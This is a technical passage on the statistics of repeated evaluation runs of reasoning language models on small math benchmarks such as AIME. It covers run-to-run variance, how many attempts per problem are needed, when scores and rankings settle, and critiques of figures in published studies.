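Wang gives a more extreme example, with 100 problems, five runs and every solve rate at 0.5. In that case, the run-score estimate of the variance has about 500 times the variance of the problem-level estimate. The problem-level estimate's advantage is smaller on a real exam, where solve rates vary. For five runs of the evenly spread model on 30 problems, the ratio is about 40.

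If something such as a busy server shifts all the answers in a run together, the run scores will show extra variation that the problem-level method misses. An evaluator with several dozen runs can calculate s both ways and treat a large gap as a sign that the attempts are not independent.

Even the better method gives only a rough estimate from two to four attempts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, but mainly to decide whether repetition is worthwhile. They tested such pilots on their 99-problem benchmark by estimating the ratio of prediction noise to data noise on half of the problems and checking it against the other half. The typical error was between 0.18 and 0.27, while the median model's ratio was about 0.34. A benchmark with 30 problems provides even less data for the estimate.

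The worst case is the near-perfect model, where two attempts per problem have a 1 in 4 chance of agreeing on both of the uncertain problems. The pilot then gives an s of zero, and an evaluator who trusted it would stop and report a margin of ±0, even though the score would be off by 3.3 points in half of those cases. The chance of full agreement falls to 1 in 16 with three attempts and 1 in 64 with four. A pilot with no disagreements is therefore a reason to make more attempts.

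An error in the pilot matters less than the ranges suggest, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of N. If the evenly spread model gets 40 attempts instead of 54, the margin is ±2.3 points instead of ±2. The recalculation in step 5 will usually correct the error, since after 40 attempts the calculated N is typically within about 3% of the right value. Eight attempts are a sensible pilot for most models and margins. The evenly spread model needs 24 even for ±3 points, so a pilot of eight adds no extra attempts.

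Recalculating the number of attempts can make the confidence interval less reliable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval is guaranteed to be reliable only if the evaluator fixes the number of queries in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops as soon as the margin looks small enough will tend to stop when the estimate of s is too low. The paper's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid wherever the evaluator stops. These intervals are generally wider than ordinary ones from the same data. An evaluator who starts with eight attempts and recalculates only once or twice should lose little reliability by using the ordinary formula.

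*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that automates the whole cycle by sampling answers until an interval around the score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine tests, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question, it cut the number of answers by 57% to 97%. Its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

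Those savings may not carry over to a 30-problem exam. For right-or-wrong answers, optstop estimates the population score, whose uncertainty includes data noise. With only 30 problems, the interval for a model with a middling score could never narrow to the five-point width used in the tests. The program would have to rely on its fallback rule, which stops when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. That rule therefore has the same weakness as waiting for the running average to flatten.

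## What repeated runs of real models have shown

The formula in the previous section gives a single-run standard deviation, s, of roughly 6 or 7 points for a model that solves about half of a 30-problem exam, and a maximum of 9.1 points for any model. Several groups have run real models dozens of times on AIME, and most of their measurements are consistent with the formula. A few published figures are not, and some common advice about the number of attempts is based on them.

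### Sixty-four runs of four models

The most complete record comes from Zhu and colleagues, who published every score from 64 runs of four models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. DeepSeek distilled all four models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from its reasoning model R1. In the table, s is calculated from the 64 published scores. The last column gives their estimate of how many attempts are needed for a margin of ±1 point at 90% confidence.

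| Model and exam | Lowest and highest run | avg@8 | avg@32 | avg@64 | s (points) | N for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 to 43.3 | 27.9 | 32.3 | 31.2 | 5.9 | 93 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 to 70.0 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 116 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 to 80.0 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 5.2 | 73 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 60.0 to 83.3 | 72.5 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 5.3 | 76 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 to 36.7 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 5.1 | 69 |
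| 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7 to 53.3 | 42.1 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 5.9 | 94 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 33.3 to 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 76 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 43.3 to 70.0 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 56.6 | 5.8 | 90 |

All eight values of s are well below the 9.1-point limit, but single runs still vary widely. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's best run solved ten more problems than its worst and scored 70.0%, which would have been a decent score for the 32B model.

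Eight attempts per problem were often too few. In four of the eight rows, avg@8 differs from avg@64 by two points or more. That is about what the formula predicts, since an s of 5.7 gives avg@8 a standard error of 2.0 points. The running averages also kept changing after eight attempts. On AIME 2025, the 7B model's average rose from 38.3% after four runs to 43.7% after ten, then fell back to 40.0%.

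Zhu and colleagues treat the average of all 64 runs as an approximation of the truth and report that the average of 32 runs is generally within about one point of it. The eight differences in the table range from 0.3 to 1.1 points. But the first 32 runs are half of the 64, which pulls the two averages together. With an s of 5.7, avg@32 should typically differ from avg@64 by 0.7 points, which matches the typical difference in the table. As an estimate of the fixed-exam score, however, avg@32 has a standard error of 1.0 point, so the comparison understates its error by a factor of √2.

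### The iterative rule

Zhu and colleagues object to the habit of picking 16, 32 or 64 attempts without a reason, and propose a rule for choosing N. It is nearly the pilot procedure from the previous section, with runs added until the calculated N is no larger than the number already made. The difference is that it estimates s from the run scores instead of problem by problem. That would be a serious weakness with a small pilot, but the paper starts with 64 runs. Its estimates for AIME, from 69 to 116, follow directly from the 64 published scores. (They match exactly if the variance is divided by 64, rather than by the usual 63.)

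Zhu and colleagues conclude that the right N depends on the model as well as on the benchmark. In theory it must, because s depends on the solve rates. Their AIME data are weak evidence for it, though. Even with 64 runs, an N calculated from run scores can easily be a third too low or too high. If all eight rows of the table had the same true s, chance would spread the eight estimates of $s^2$ about as widely as they are in fact spread. For models of this type, it is reasonable to use a single value of 5.7 points, which gives these requirements:

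| Margin | N at 90% confidence | N at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 88 | 125 |
| ±2 points | 22 | 32 |
| ±3 points | 10 | 14 |

The benchmark makes a clearer difference. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 multiple-choice questions, the four models needed 26, 28, 14 and 14 attempts per question for ±1 point. The larger number of questions explains most of the reduction, but scaling down the AIME 2024 figures by the number of questions alone would give 14, 18, 11 and 12. The two smallest models vary more per question on GPQA than on AIME, probably because they can guess. A model that can't solve a problem has a solve rate near 0 on AIME but may have one near 25% on a four-option question.

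As a check, the paper compares its final estimates with the 64-run averages. In three of the eight AIME cases, the 64-run average lies outside the estimated interval of ±1 point. Zhu and colleagues interpret these failures as another sign that N depends on the model and benchmark. However, the 64-run average also has an error, typically 0.7 points, so even a perfect procedure would produce two or three such failures in eight cases.

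One of the failures, the 32B model on AIME 2025, is harder to explain by chance. Its 64-run average is 56.6%, but the final estimate is 53.9%. Two independent measurements of these sizes should differ by about 0.9 points, and a gap of 2.7 points would appear in only about one in 30 sets of eight such comparisons. The final estimate can't come from adding 26 runs to the original 64, as the rule prescribes, because those 26 runs would have had to average 47%, and only four of the first 64 scored that low. It therefore seems to come from a fresh set of runs, and some condition may have changed between the two sets.

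### Repeats that agree too closely

Zhu and colleagues measured every model a second time with the same configuration to find out how much a 64-run average varies without any change in setup. Two independent 64-run averages should differ by about one point. On AIME 2024, the two measurements differed by 0.0 points for the 1.5B and 32B models, 0.1 for the 14B model and 1.4 for the 7B model.

The full results cover 20 models on two exams. The reported difference is 0.0 in 33 of the 40 comparisons. If the measurements were independent, about two of the 40 would agree that closely.

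The second measurement must therefore have repeated much of the first. Zhu and colleagues left the seed unset, expecting vLLM, the program that ran the models, to choose a new one for every answer. The pattern suggests that the random generator instead started from the same state each time a series began, which would have produced mostly the same 64 runs. Within one series, the runs behave like independent draws. The first and second halves of the eight AIME series typically differ by 1.4 points, as the formula predicts.

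Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish exact replay, in which a second evaluation reproduces the same outputs, from distributional reproducibility, in which fresh outputs give statistically similar results. This experiment conflates the two. A replay shows that the software is consistent, but not how far a score would move with new random draws. An evaluator who repeats the whole measurement to check a standard error has to make sure that the seeds change.

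The same problem affects an experiment that seems to support using only eight attempts. Zhu and colleagues chose 16 seeds at random and, for each seed, had the models answer every problem up to 16 times with the same seed. They report results for each combination of four models, three benchmarks and 16 seeds. Of these 192 results, 136 (more than 70%) had stopped changing by the eighth repetition. For the 1.5B and 7B models, every result had stopped changing by the second.

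With the seed fixed, the model mostly repeats its answers, and only small differences in the machine's arithmetic can change them. The result measures how soon those differences stop affecting the average. It isn't evidence that eight separate random attempts are enough.

The repetitions added little information, as the variation between seeds shows. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model's average over 16 repetitions ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% depending on the seed, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the repetitions had been independent attempts, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5 points. A standard deviation of 4.8 would be expected from averaging only one or two runs. With its best seed, the 14B model scored 76.2%, higher than the 32B model scored with any of its 16 seeds.

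### Twenty seeds and a standard deviation of 15

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC'23 and MATH-500, using 20 seeds for each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. If attempts are independent, a standard deviation of 15 points is impossible on the fixed 30 problems of AIME 2024. It is also impossible on the 40 problems of AMC'23, where the maximum is 7.9 points.

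The paper's own results table shows smaller values. It covers many more models, with ten seeds each on the small exams, and the largest standard deviation is 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025. One model reaches 9.0 on AMC'23, slightly over the limit, but an estimate from ten runs can exceed it by chance. The "15" probably describes the distance between high and low runs in the paper's plots. A reader who took it for s and wanted a margin of ±2 points would calculate 217 attempts per problem, almost seven times the 32 needed when s is 5.7.

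Ten of the table's models are DeepSeek's 1.5B model or versions of it that other groups trained further. Their standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 3.3 to 7.7 points, but these differences are no evidence that any version is steadier than the others. If all ten had a true s of 5.4, estimates from ten runs would usually fall between 3.0 and 7.9.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for exams of this size. They averaged between one and ten randomly chosen runs, repeated this many times and plotted how much the averages varied. The variation was extreme for one run, still large for two and much smaller by ten. The standard error falls smoothly with 1/√N, so ten is not a threshold, only the largest number they plotted. For an s of 5.7, ten attempts per problem give a 95% margin of ±3.5 points, or about one problem on a 30-problem exam. Ten is therefore a defensible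 minimum for a rough score, but too few for claims about differences of one or two points.

Even that minimum was enough to overturn some published claims. The Open-RS developers further trained DeepSeek's 1.5B model to make three new models, and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the three models on AIME 2024 with ten seeds and measured scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model.

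### Larger and newer models

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a wider range of models in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, running their own two models and several competitors 50 times each on AIME 2025. Their data can be used to test the previous section's planning rule, which estimates s from the average score alone.

| Model | Average on AIME 2025 | Measured s | s from the rule |
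|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 51.5% | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1% | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| o1 | 71.4% | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.5% | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The rule does well on these seven measurements and the eight from Zhu and colleagues. Its estimates range from 3% too low to 37% too high, and the median error is 9% too high, so an evaluator who relied on it would usually make slightly more attempts than necessary. Wang's warning about distilled models came true in only one of the eight cases from Zhu and colleagues. The rule also works on HMMT February 2025, where Abdin and colleagues used 64 runs. Their two models had standard deviations of 6.2 and 6.3 points, and the rule gives 6.4 for both.

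In the same report, single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B score from 30% to 70%, and those of o3-mini from 70% to 100%. With 50 runs and an s of 5.8 points, the best and worst runs should be only about 26 points apart, not 40. The ranges may be wider partly because Abdin and colleagues show the scores as smoothed curves, which extend beyond the most extreme runs. They also observe that models with very high or very low averages have narrower distributions, as the formula requires.

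They also warn that two five-run averages of the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025. If s is 5.7, two such averages typically differ by 3.6 points. A gap of at least 5 points should occur in about one pair in six and a gap of at least 10 in fewer than one in 100, so an evaluator comparing many pairs would see both.

Five runs are also too few to measure s from the run scores. Abdin and colleagues ran each model only five times on AIME 2024, and the standard deviations ranged from 1.8 points for Phi-4-reasoning-plus to 6.5 for o1. An estimate from five scores can easily be anywhere from a third of the true value to 1.7 times that value. The low figure for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is therefore poor evidence that the model is unusually stable.

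*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports standard errors for AIME 2024 with 16, 32 and 64 attempts. Multiplying each by √N should give the same s, and the results are 7.2, 6.8 and 5.6 points. The first two are close, but an s of 7.2 would make the standard error with 64 attempts 0.9 points rather than the reported 0.7. The paper doesn't report how many repetitions it used to estimate each standard error, and if there were few, the discrepancy could be chance. All three values of s are within the range of the other studies.

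Measurements from 2026 are less detailed, and several are of small models. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of signals inside reasoning models, repeated each evaluation eight times. It reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME and below 2 on GPQA, which it calls consistently small. If these are standard deviations of single-run scores, a value of 5 would still give the eight-run average a 95% margin of ±3.5 points.

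*HintMR* (2026) tests whether hints from another model help a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's 7B model. It reports standard errors of at most 1.6 points over eight runs. Multiplying by √8 gives an s of 2.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2024, lower than in most other studies. Low standard errors, which the paper takes as a sign of stable performance, can also result from consistent failure. In two settings on AIME 2025, the model solved no problems in any run, so its standard error was zero.

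The *HintMR* evaluation appears to have left out one of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Without hints, the model averaged 18.10%. Eight runs of 30 problems would give 240 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 240 gives that percentage. Eight runs of 29 problems would give 232, and 42 correct out of 232 is 18.10%. The other three AIME 2024 averages also fit 29 problems.

Newer models may also be more consistent. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Models of the GPT-4 family changed their answer on about 35% of the problems, and Grok 4 on about 10%. If every change was between right and wrong, the GPT-4 models would have about 3.5 times Grok 4's variance and need 3.5 times as many attempts. On a 30-problem exam with similar solve rates, s would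 be about 6.2 points for the GPT-4 family and 3.3 for Grok 4.

That study also reports that going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points. If prediction noise were the only source of error, the reduction would have been 42%. The smaller drop suggests that the standard error also includes differences between problems, which repeated runs don't reduce. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues describe the decline as roughly following 1/√N, but their figures don't match that rate.

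*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests how well models keep their reasoning ability through further training. It uses 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, with four attempts at each, and gives an interval of about ±13 to ±16 points. Prediction noise can account for at most ±6.4 points on a single score, or ±9.0 on the difference between two, so most of the stated uncertainty must come from having only 59 problems.

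### What averaging can't remove

These calculations all apply to a model under fixed settings. The 95% interval from 64 attempts extends only about 1.4 points either way, so if a different prompt lowers a model's solve rates by an average of three points, the interval measured with that prompt will probably not include the score under the original prompt.

Several of these studies changed one setting at a time. The table lists the largest score shifts they found on AIME or, for the nine-model comparisons, on any of three mathematics benchmarks.

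| What changed | Largest shift (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computer cluster | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Evaluation program | 4.5 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Version of the exam text | 3.9 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the problem | 3.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
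| Number of processors sharing the model | 2.2 | Zhu and colleagues |

These maxima overstate the settings' effects because every score used to compute them contains prediction noise. The largest of many noisy differences would be sizeable even if the settings had no effect.

The evidence is strongest for temperature. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 11 values and averaged over ten seeds on the small exams. The best and worst of 11 such averages on AIME would differ by about six points by chance, so a gap of 15 points is too large to dismiss. They found that accuracy tended to improve with temperature. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports the opposite for one model, whose avg@64 on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 45.4% when the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1.0. That drop is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. On AIME 2024 the same change lowered the score by only 0.8 points,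 which could be noise. The best temperature evidently differs between models, and Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning it for each one.

Top-p, another sampling setting, restricts each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Hochlehnert and colleagues again tried 11 values, and higher ones generally gave better scores. This trend is better evidence that top-p affects scores than the maximum difference of eight points, which is not far above what chance would produce.

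Hardware can change individual answers through rounding, but tests on five computer clusters don't establish that it moves a model's long-run average by several points. Average scores on AIME 2024 varied between the clusters by up to eight points for a 1.5B model and by six for a 7B model. Even on identical machines, five ten-run averages would typically span about four points, and one time in 20 they would span seven or more.

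Evaluation programs differ in how they phrase the prompt and extract the final answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two of them with three seeds per model and describe the differences as generally one or two points. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, and the other scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. With three runs on each side, that 4.5-point gap is about one standard error, so the comparison is too small to show whether the choice of program matters.

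Zhu and colleagues used 64 attempts per problem, so their comparisons are more precise. But they judge each shift against the difference between their two identical measurements, which was usually 0.0. As explained above, that is far too small, and it makes almost any change look important. A threshold of about two points would be fairer, because two independent 64-run averages of the same model would differ by more than that only 5% of the time.

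By that standard, the position of the instruction made no clear difference. Placing it before the problem instead of after moved the score by more than two points in 3 of 40 comparisons, and chance alone would produce two such cases. Changing the number of processors sharing the model moved the score past the threshold in 1 of 32 comparisons, also about the rate expected from chance.

The exam text did affect scores. Some AIME problems come with a diagram, and public copies of the exams differ in which diagrams they include. One version has code that draws every diagram, another omits those that aren't needed for the solution, and a third version, of AIME 2024, has none. Switching between versions moved the score by more than two points in 11 of 40 cases. Chance would explain about four of these, even if each reported shift is the larger of two comparisons. Most models also scored higher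 with all the diagrams included, a more consistent pattern than noise would produce.

Settings affect scores on multiple-choice tests even more. On GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues changed the order of the option labels and the position of the correct answer. The largest shifts were 16.0 and 12.4 points. On this benchmark, 14 to 28 attempts per question are enough for a margin of ±1.

These shifts limit how much extra attempts can improve a comparison between a new score and a published one. Suppose unknown differences in settings typically move the score by two points, and s is 5.7. The combined typical error is then 2.5 points with 16 attempts per problem, 2.1 with 64, and slightly over 2.0 with 256. Beyond about 16 attempts, matching the settings reduces the error more than adding attempts does. Zhu and colleagues recommend rerunning the older model under the new model's conditions instead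 of copying its official score.

An evaluator can also draw each attempt's prompt or temperature at random from a stated list. The average then estimates performance over the whole list, and the usual standard error applies to it. Hariri and colleagues point out that results from working through a fixed set of configurations are not random draws from a single process. The spread between those results shows how sensitive the model is to its settings, but dividing it by √N would not give a standard error.

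## How the number of attempts until a score or ranking settles is distributed

An evaluator can use the formula $N = (zs/\varepsilon)^2$ to find how likely avg@N is to be within a margin ε of the fixed-exam score at one chosen N. Someone who keeps adding runs and watching the running average needs to know the settling time, which is the number of attempts per problem after which the average stays within the margin permanently. The settling time would vary if the same model took the same exam again, so it has a distribution, and one observed value does not reliably predict the next.

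Suppose a model's fixed-exam score is 60%, the margin is ±2 points, and the first five runs score 63.3%, 56.7%, 66.7%, 60.0% and 56.7%. The running average after each run is 63.3%, 60.0%, 62.2%, 61.7% and 60.7%. It equals the fixed-exam score after two runs, is outside the margin after three, and is back inside after four. If it stays inside from then on, the settling time is 4 runs.

### Estimating the distribution from recorded runs

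Nobody knows the true fixed-exam score, so nobody can observe a settling time directly. An evaluator who has recorded several dozen runs can estimate the distribution by resampling them:

1. Average all the recorded runs. This average is the reference value.
2. Draw runs from the record at random, putting each one back after drawing it, to make a long sequence of, say, 1,000 runs.
3. Calculate the running average after every draw and find the last draw at which it is at least ε away from the reference. The settling time is the next draw.
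4. Repeat this 10,000 times. For each n, plot the share of sequences with a settling time of n or less.

Drawing runs with replacement makes the reference the exact long-run average of the draws and lets a sequence continue well beyond the number of recorded runs. The sequence has to be long because one that stops at 100 draws can't show an exit at draw 150.

The cumulative curve shows the fraction of evaluations that would have settled by each number of attempts. It crosses 0.5 at the median, when half would have settled, and 0.95 at the number of attempts that would be enough for 19 in 20. The 95% point is the one to plan with, because the number of attempts needed has a long upper tail and the median can be several times smaller.

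Sometimes the curve levels off below 1. If it ends at 0.7, 30% of the sequences hadn't settled when they stopped. Such a curve still shows the median but not the 95% point, and a mean over only the settled sequences would be too low. Longer sequences usually fix this for a single score, but they don't help if the quantity converges to something other than the reference, which can happen with rankings.

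*Don't Pass@k* offers some support for resampling. It simulated 11 models with known solve rates on 30 problems and tracked how closely their ranking matched the true one as attempts accumulated. Resampling a single set of 80 attempts gave nearly the same curves as generating 1,000 fresh sets. Resampling whole runs and resampling answers separately for each problem gave similar results.

### A formula for the settling time

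For large numbers of runs, a formula can replace the resampling. *On the Last Time and the Number of Times* (Hjort and Fenstad, 1992) gives the distribution of the last exit from a margin for a wide class of estimates, the simplest of which is a running average.

After n runs, the error of the running average is the sum of n independent deviations divided by n. Each deviation has standard deviation s, so the sum behaves like $sW(n)$, where $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at 0 and whose change over a period of length $t$ has variance $t$. The error is therefore about $sW(n)/n$.

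The proof, in the online version *On the last time and the number of times* (2026), uses a trick that amounts to running time backwards. If $W$ is a Brownian motion, so is $B(t) = tW(1/t)$. Setting $t = 1/n$ turns the error into $sB(1/n)$. All the runs from n to infinity now correspond to the short period between time 0 and time $1/n$, and the average has settled by run n if $s|B(t)|$ stays below ε throughout that period. A Brownian path over a period of length $1/n$ looks like one over a period of length 1, shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so

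$$P(\text{settled by } n) = P\left(\max_{0\le t\le 1}|B(t)| < \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n}{s}\right).$$

*Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) gives the probability that this maximum is at most $x$:

$$D(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(e^{-a} - \frac{e^{-9a}}{3} + \frac{e^{-25a}}{5} - \dots\right), \qquad a = \frac{\pi^2}{8x^2}.$$

$D(x)$ reaches 0.95 at $x = 2.24$. For a 95% chance of having settled, an evaluator therefore needs

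$$n = \left(\frac{2.24\,s}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

The formula for a single check uses 1.96 instead of 2.24, so a score needs about 1.31 times as many attempts, or (2.24/1.96)², to stay inside the margin for good as to be inside it at one check. For the evenly spread model, where s is 7.45 points, staying within ±1 point takes about 279 attempts per problem, compared with 214 for a single check.

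At 214 runs, $D(1.96)$ is 0.90, so an average that has a 95% chance of being inside the margin at that point has a 90% chance of being inside and staying there. The chance of failure doubles from 5% to 10%. Traced backwards from an infinite number of runs, the average starts at the true value and wanders away from it. Once it touches the edge of the margin, it is equally likely to be outside or inside when it gets back to run n, so for every history that is outside at run n, there is another that touches the edge at a later run but is inside at n.

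The next table assumes s is 5.7 points, the typical value from the 64-run experiments in the previous section. The 90% column matches the usual single-check requirement at 95% confidence.

| Margin | 50% have settled by | 90% have settled by | 95% have settled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 43 | 125 | 164 |
| ±2 points | 11 | 32 | 41 |
| ±3 points | 5 | 14 | 19 |

These figures are slightly too high because the formula treats the average as changing continuously, while the actual average changes only when a run ends. The difference is a few percent for a margin of ±1 point and larger when the figures are small.

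Hjort and Fenstad also studied how many times the estimate is outside the margin. For the evenly spread model and a margin of ±1 point, the last exit comes after about 102 runs on average, but the estimate is outside the margin after only about 56 of them. It is inside the margin for nearly half of the time before its last exit, so finding it there, even for a stretch of runs, is weak evidence that it has settled.

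Settling times are proportional to $s^2$, so they are only as reliable as the estimate of $s$. An evaluator with only a few runs should therefore estimate $s$ problem by problem and use the formula instead of resampling whole runs.

### Why the final average can't serve as the truth

If the resampling is skipped and the average of all the recorded runs is treated as the true score, the running average of those same runs always settles within the margin by the last run. Sarkar's stopping test has the same flaw.

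Call the total number of runs $N_{\max}$. Because the final average includes the first n runs, the standard deviation of the difference between it and avg@n is only

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N_{\max}}},$$

while the true standard error of avg@n is $s/\sqrt n$. The table compares them for 80 runs and an s of 5.7 points.

| Runs so far | Apparent error (points) | True standard error (points) |
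|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 76 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.6 |

The apparent error is nearly right for the first quarter of the runs but much too small towards the end. A settling curve built this way reaches 1 by run 80 for any margin, but by the formula, 23% of evaluations with this s would not yet have settled within ±1 point.

Drawing runs with replacement from the original record solves the problem, as long as each new sequence is compared with the average of that record and not with its own final average. Shuffling the recorded runs doesn't solve it, because every shuffled sequence ends at the same average.

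### When a ranking settles

*Don't Pass@k* applies the same idea to rankings. It defines convergence@n as the smallest number of attempts per problem at which the ranking of the models matches the ranking from all 80 attempts and does not change afterwards. A match means that every model is in the same place in both rankings.

The experiment used AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025, which have 30 problems each. The main results cover 11 models, counting OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b three times because it ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Nine more models brought the total to 20. Each model attempted every problem 80 times at a temperature of 0.6, giving 192,000 answers. The paper then generated 100,000 resampled sequences of 80 runs for each exam and recorded when the ranking settled in each. The results are for an estimator called Bayes@N, but they also apply to avg@N because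 the two always rank models in the same order.

| Exam | Mean settling time, 11 models | Slowest of 100,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | not stated | 75 |
| AIME 2025 | unsettled at 80 | unsettled at 80 |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 | 78 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 68 |

The paper is inconsistent about AIME 2025. The caption of its main figure lists it among the exams where the ranking converges, but the text describes it as the one exception. Both could be partly right if some sequences settled and others didn't. Since at least one sequence did not settle, and other results in the paper suggest unresolved ties, it is safest to treat the AIME 2025 ranking as unsettled.

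A ranking needs far fewer attempts to be nearly right than to be exactly right. The paper measures closeness by Kendall's τ, which (without ties) is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On all four exams, τ against the 80-attempt ranking was above 0.90 by 10 attempts per problem. A τ of 0.90 means that 5% of pairs are in the wrong order, which is two or three of the 55 pairs among 11 models. Further attempts serve almost entirely to correct the order of those few pairs. AIME 2025 was again the exception, with a τ of still only about 0.95 at 80 attempts.

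About 10 attempts per problem are therefore enough to show roughly where a model stands. An exact ranking from first to eleventh takes several times as many, and on some exams it isn't possible.

### The closest pair decides

In the paper's simulation, the extra attempts are needed to separate two of the 11 models, whose true average solve rates are 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 attempts per problem, the better one ranks higher 83.7% of the time. This rises to 94.7% with about 199 attempts and 96.9% with about 285. The paper's example ranking, based on 80 simulated attempts, has the two models in the wrong order.

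The number of attempts needed to separate two models grows with the inverse square of the gap between their average scores. The best simulated model averages 73.3%, about 11 points above the next one, and with similar noise about three attempts per problem would separate them as reliably as 199 separate the close pair. The full ranking settles only when every pair has settled, and 199 attempts would not have been enough for that. One model averages 36.0%, just below two at 36.4%, and that 0.4-point gap would take about 2,400 attempts to resolve. The two models at 36.4% are exactly tied, so their order never settles.

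Running time backwards also gives the settling time of a pair. Let δ be the gap between the two fixed-exam scores and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the difference between their single-run scores. The order has settled once the running difference has crossed zero for the last time, and

$$P(\text{order settled by } n) = P\left(|Z| < \frac{\delta\sqrt n}{s_d}\right),$$

where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve. The mean settling time is $(s_d/\delta)^2$ and the 95% point is 3.84 times that. The doubling rule holds here too: the chance that the order is wrong at n or at some later point is twice the chance that it is wrong at n. In the simulated pair, the order is wrong 16.3% of the time after 80 attempts, so there is about a 33% chance that it hasn't settled.

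The settling times reported for the real models are hard to reconcile with this formula. Hariri and colleagues, in their follow-up study of ranking rules, list average scores and single-run standard deviations for the same 20 models. On HMMT 2025, gpt-oss-20b averaged 45.5% at medium effort and 44.9% at high effort, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 6.9 points. If 0.6 points is the true gap, this pair needs about 220 attempts per problem on average to settle, and about 840 for a 95% chance of settling. Yet the reported mean settling time for the whole HMMT ranking is 44.2 attempts per problem.

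The explanation probably lies in how the sequences were made. All 100,000 settled, the slowest at 78. Shuffling the 80 recorded runs would produce this pattern, because every shuffled sequence ends at the reference ranking. The paper describes the sequences as bootstrap samples, which normally means drawing with replacement, but then about 27% of them would have ended with these two models in reverse order and never matched the reference. If the runs were shuffled, 44.2 and 27.1 measure how soon an 80-run study reaches its own final ranking. The number of attempts needed to reach the true ranking is higher, possibly several times higher for HMMT.

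Shuffling would also explain why only AIME 2025 failed to converge. On that benchmark, the same two settings of gpt-oss-20b scored 69.0% and 68.9%, a difference of at most four right answers out of 2,400 attempts each. One run typically changes the difference by almost three answers, so some sequences reach the final order only on the 80th run, which the paper's definition doesn't count as converging. If the true gap is below 0.2 points, the pair's order would take more than 2,000 attempts per problem to settle on average. The order of the two settings on AIME 2025 therefore has little practical meaning. The paper's remedy is to let models share a rank when their intervals don't separate them.

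At low effort, gpt-oss-20b scored anywhere from 26.7% to 80.0% on single runs of AIME 2025. The standard deviation was 14.5 points, far above the 9.1-point maximum expected from independent attempts, and 80 runs are too many for chance to explain the excess. On HMMT and BrUMO, the same configuration had ordinary standard deviations of 5.1 and 5.3 points. Some condition must have changed between the AIME runs or affected many answers within a run. Shuffling and resampling both treat the runs as interchangeable, so a settling curve won't reveal such a change, but plotting the scores in the order the runs were made might.

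### More models, later settling

*Don't Pass@k* studied how the number of models affects settling time by picking 50 groups of five models, 20 groups of ten and 20 groups of fifteen from the pool of 20. It calculated each group's mean settling time over 100,000 sequences. The table gives the lowest and highest group means.

| Exam | 5 models | 10 models | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.6 to 79.0 | 60.3 to 79.3 | 76.1 to 79.9 |
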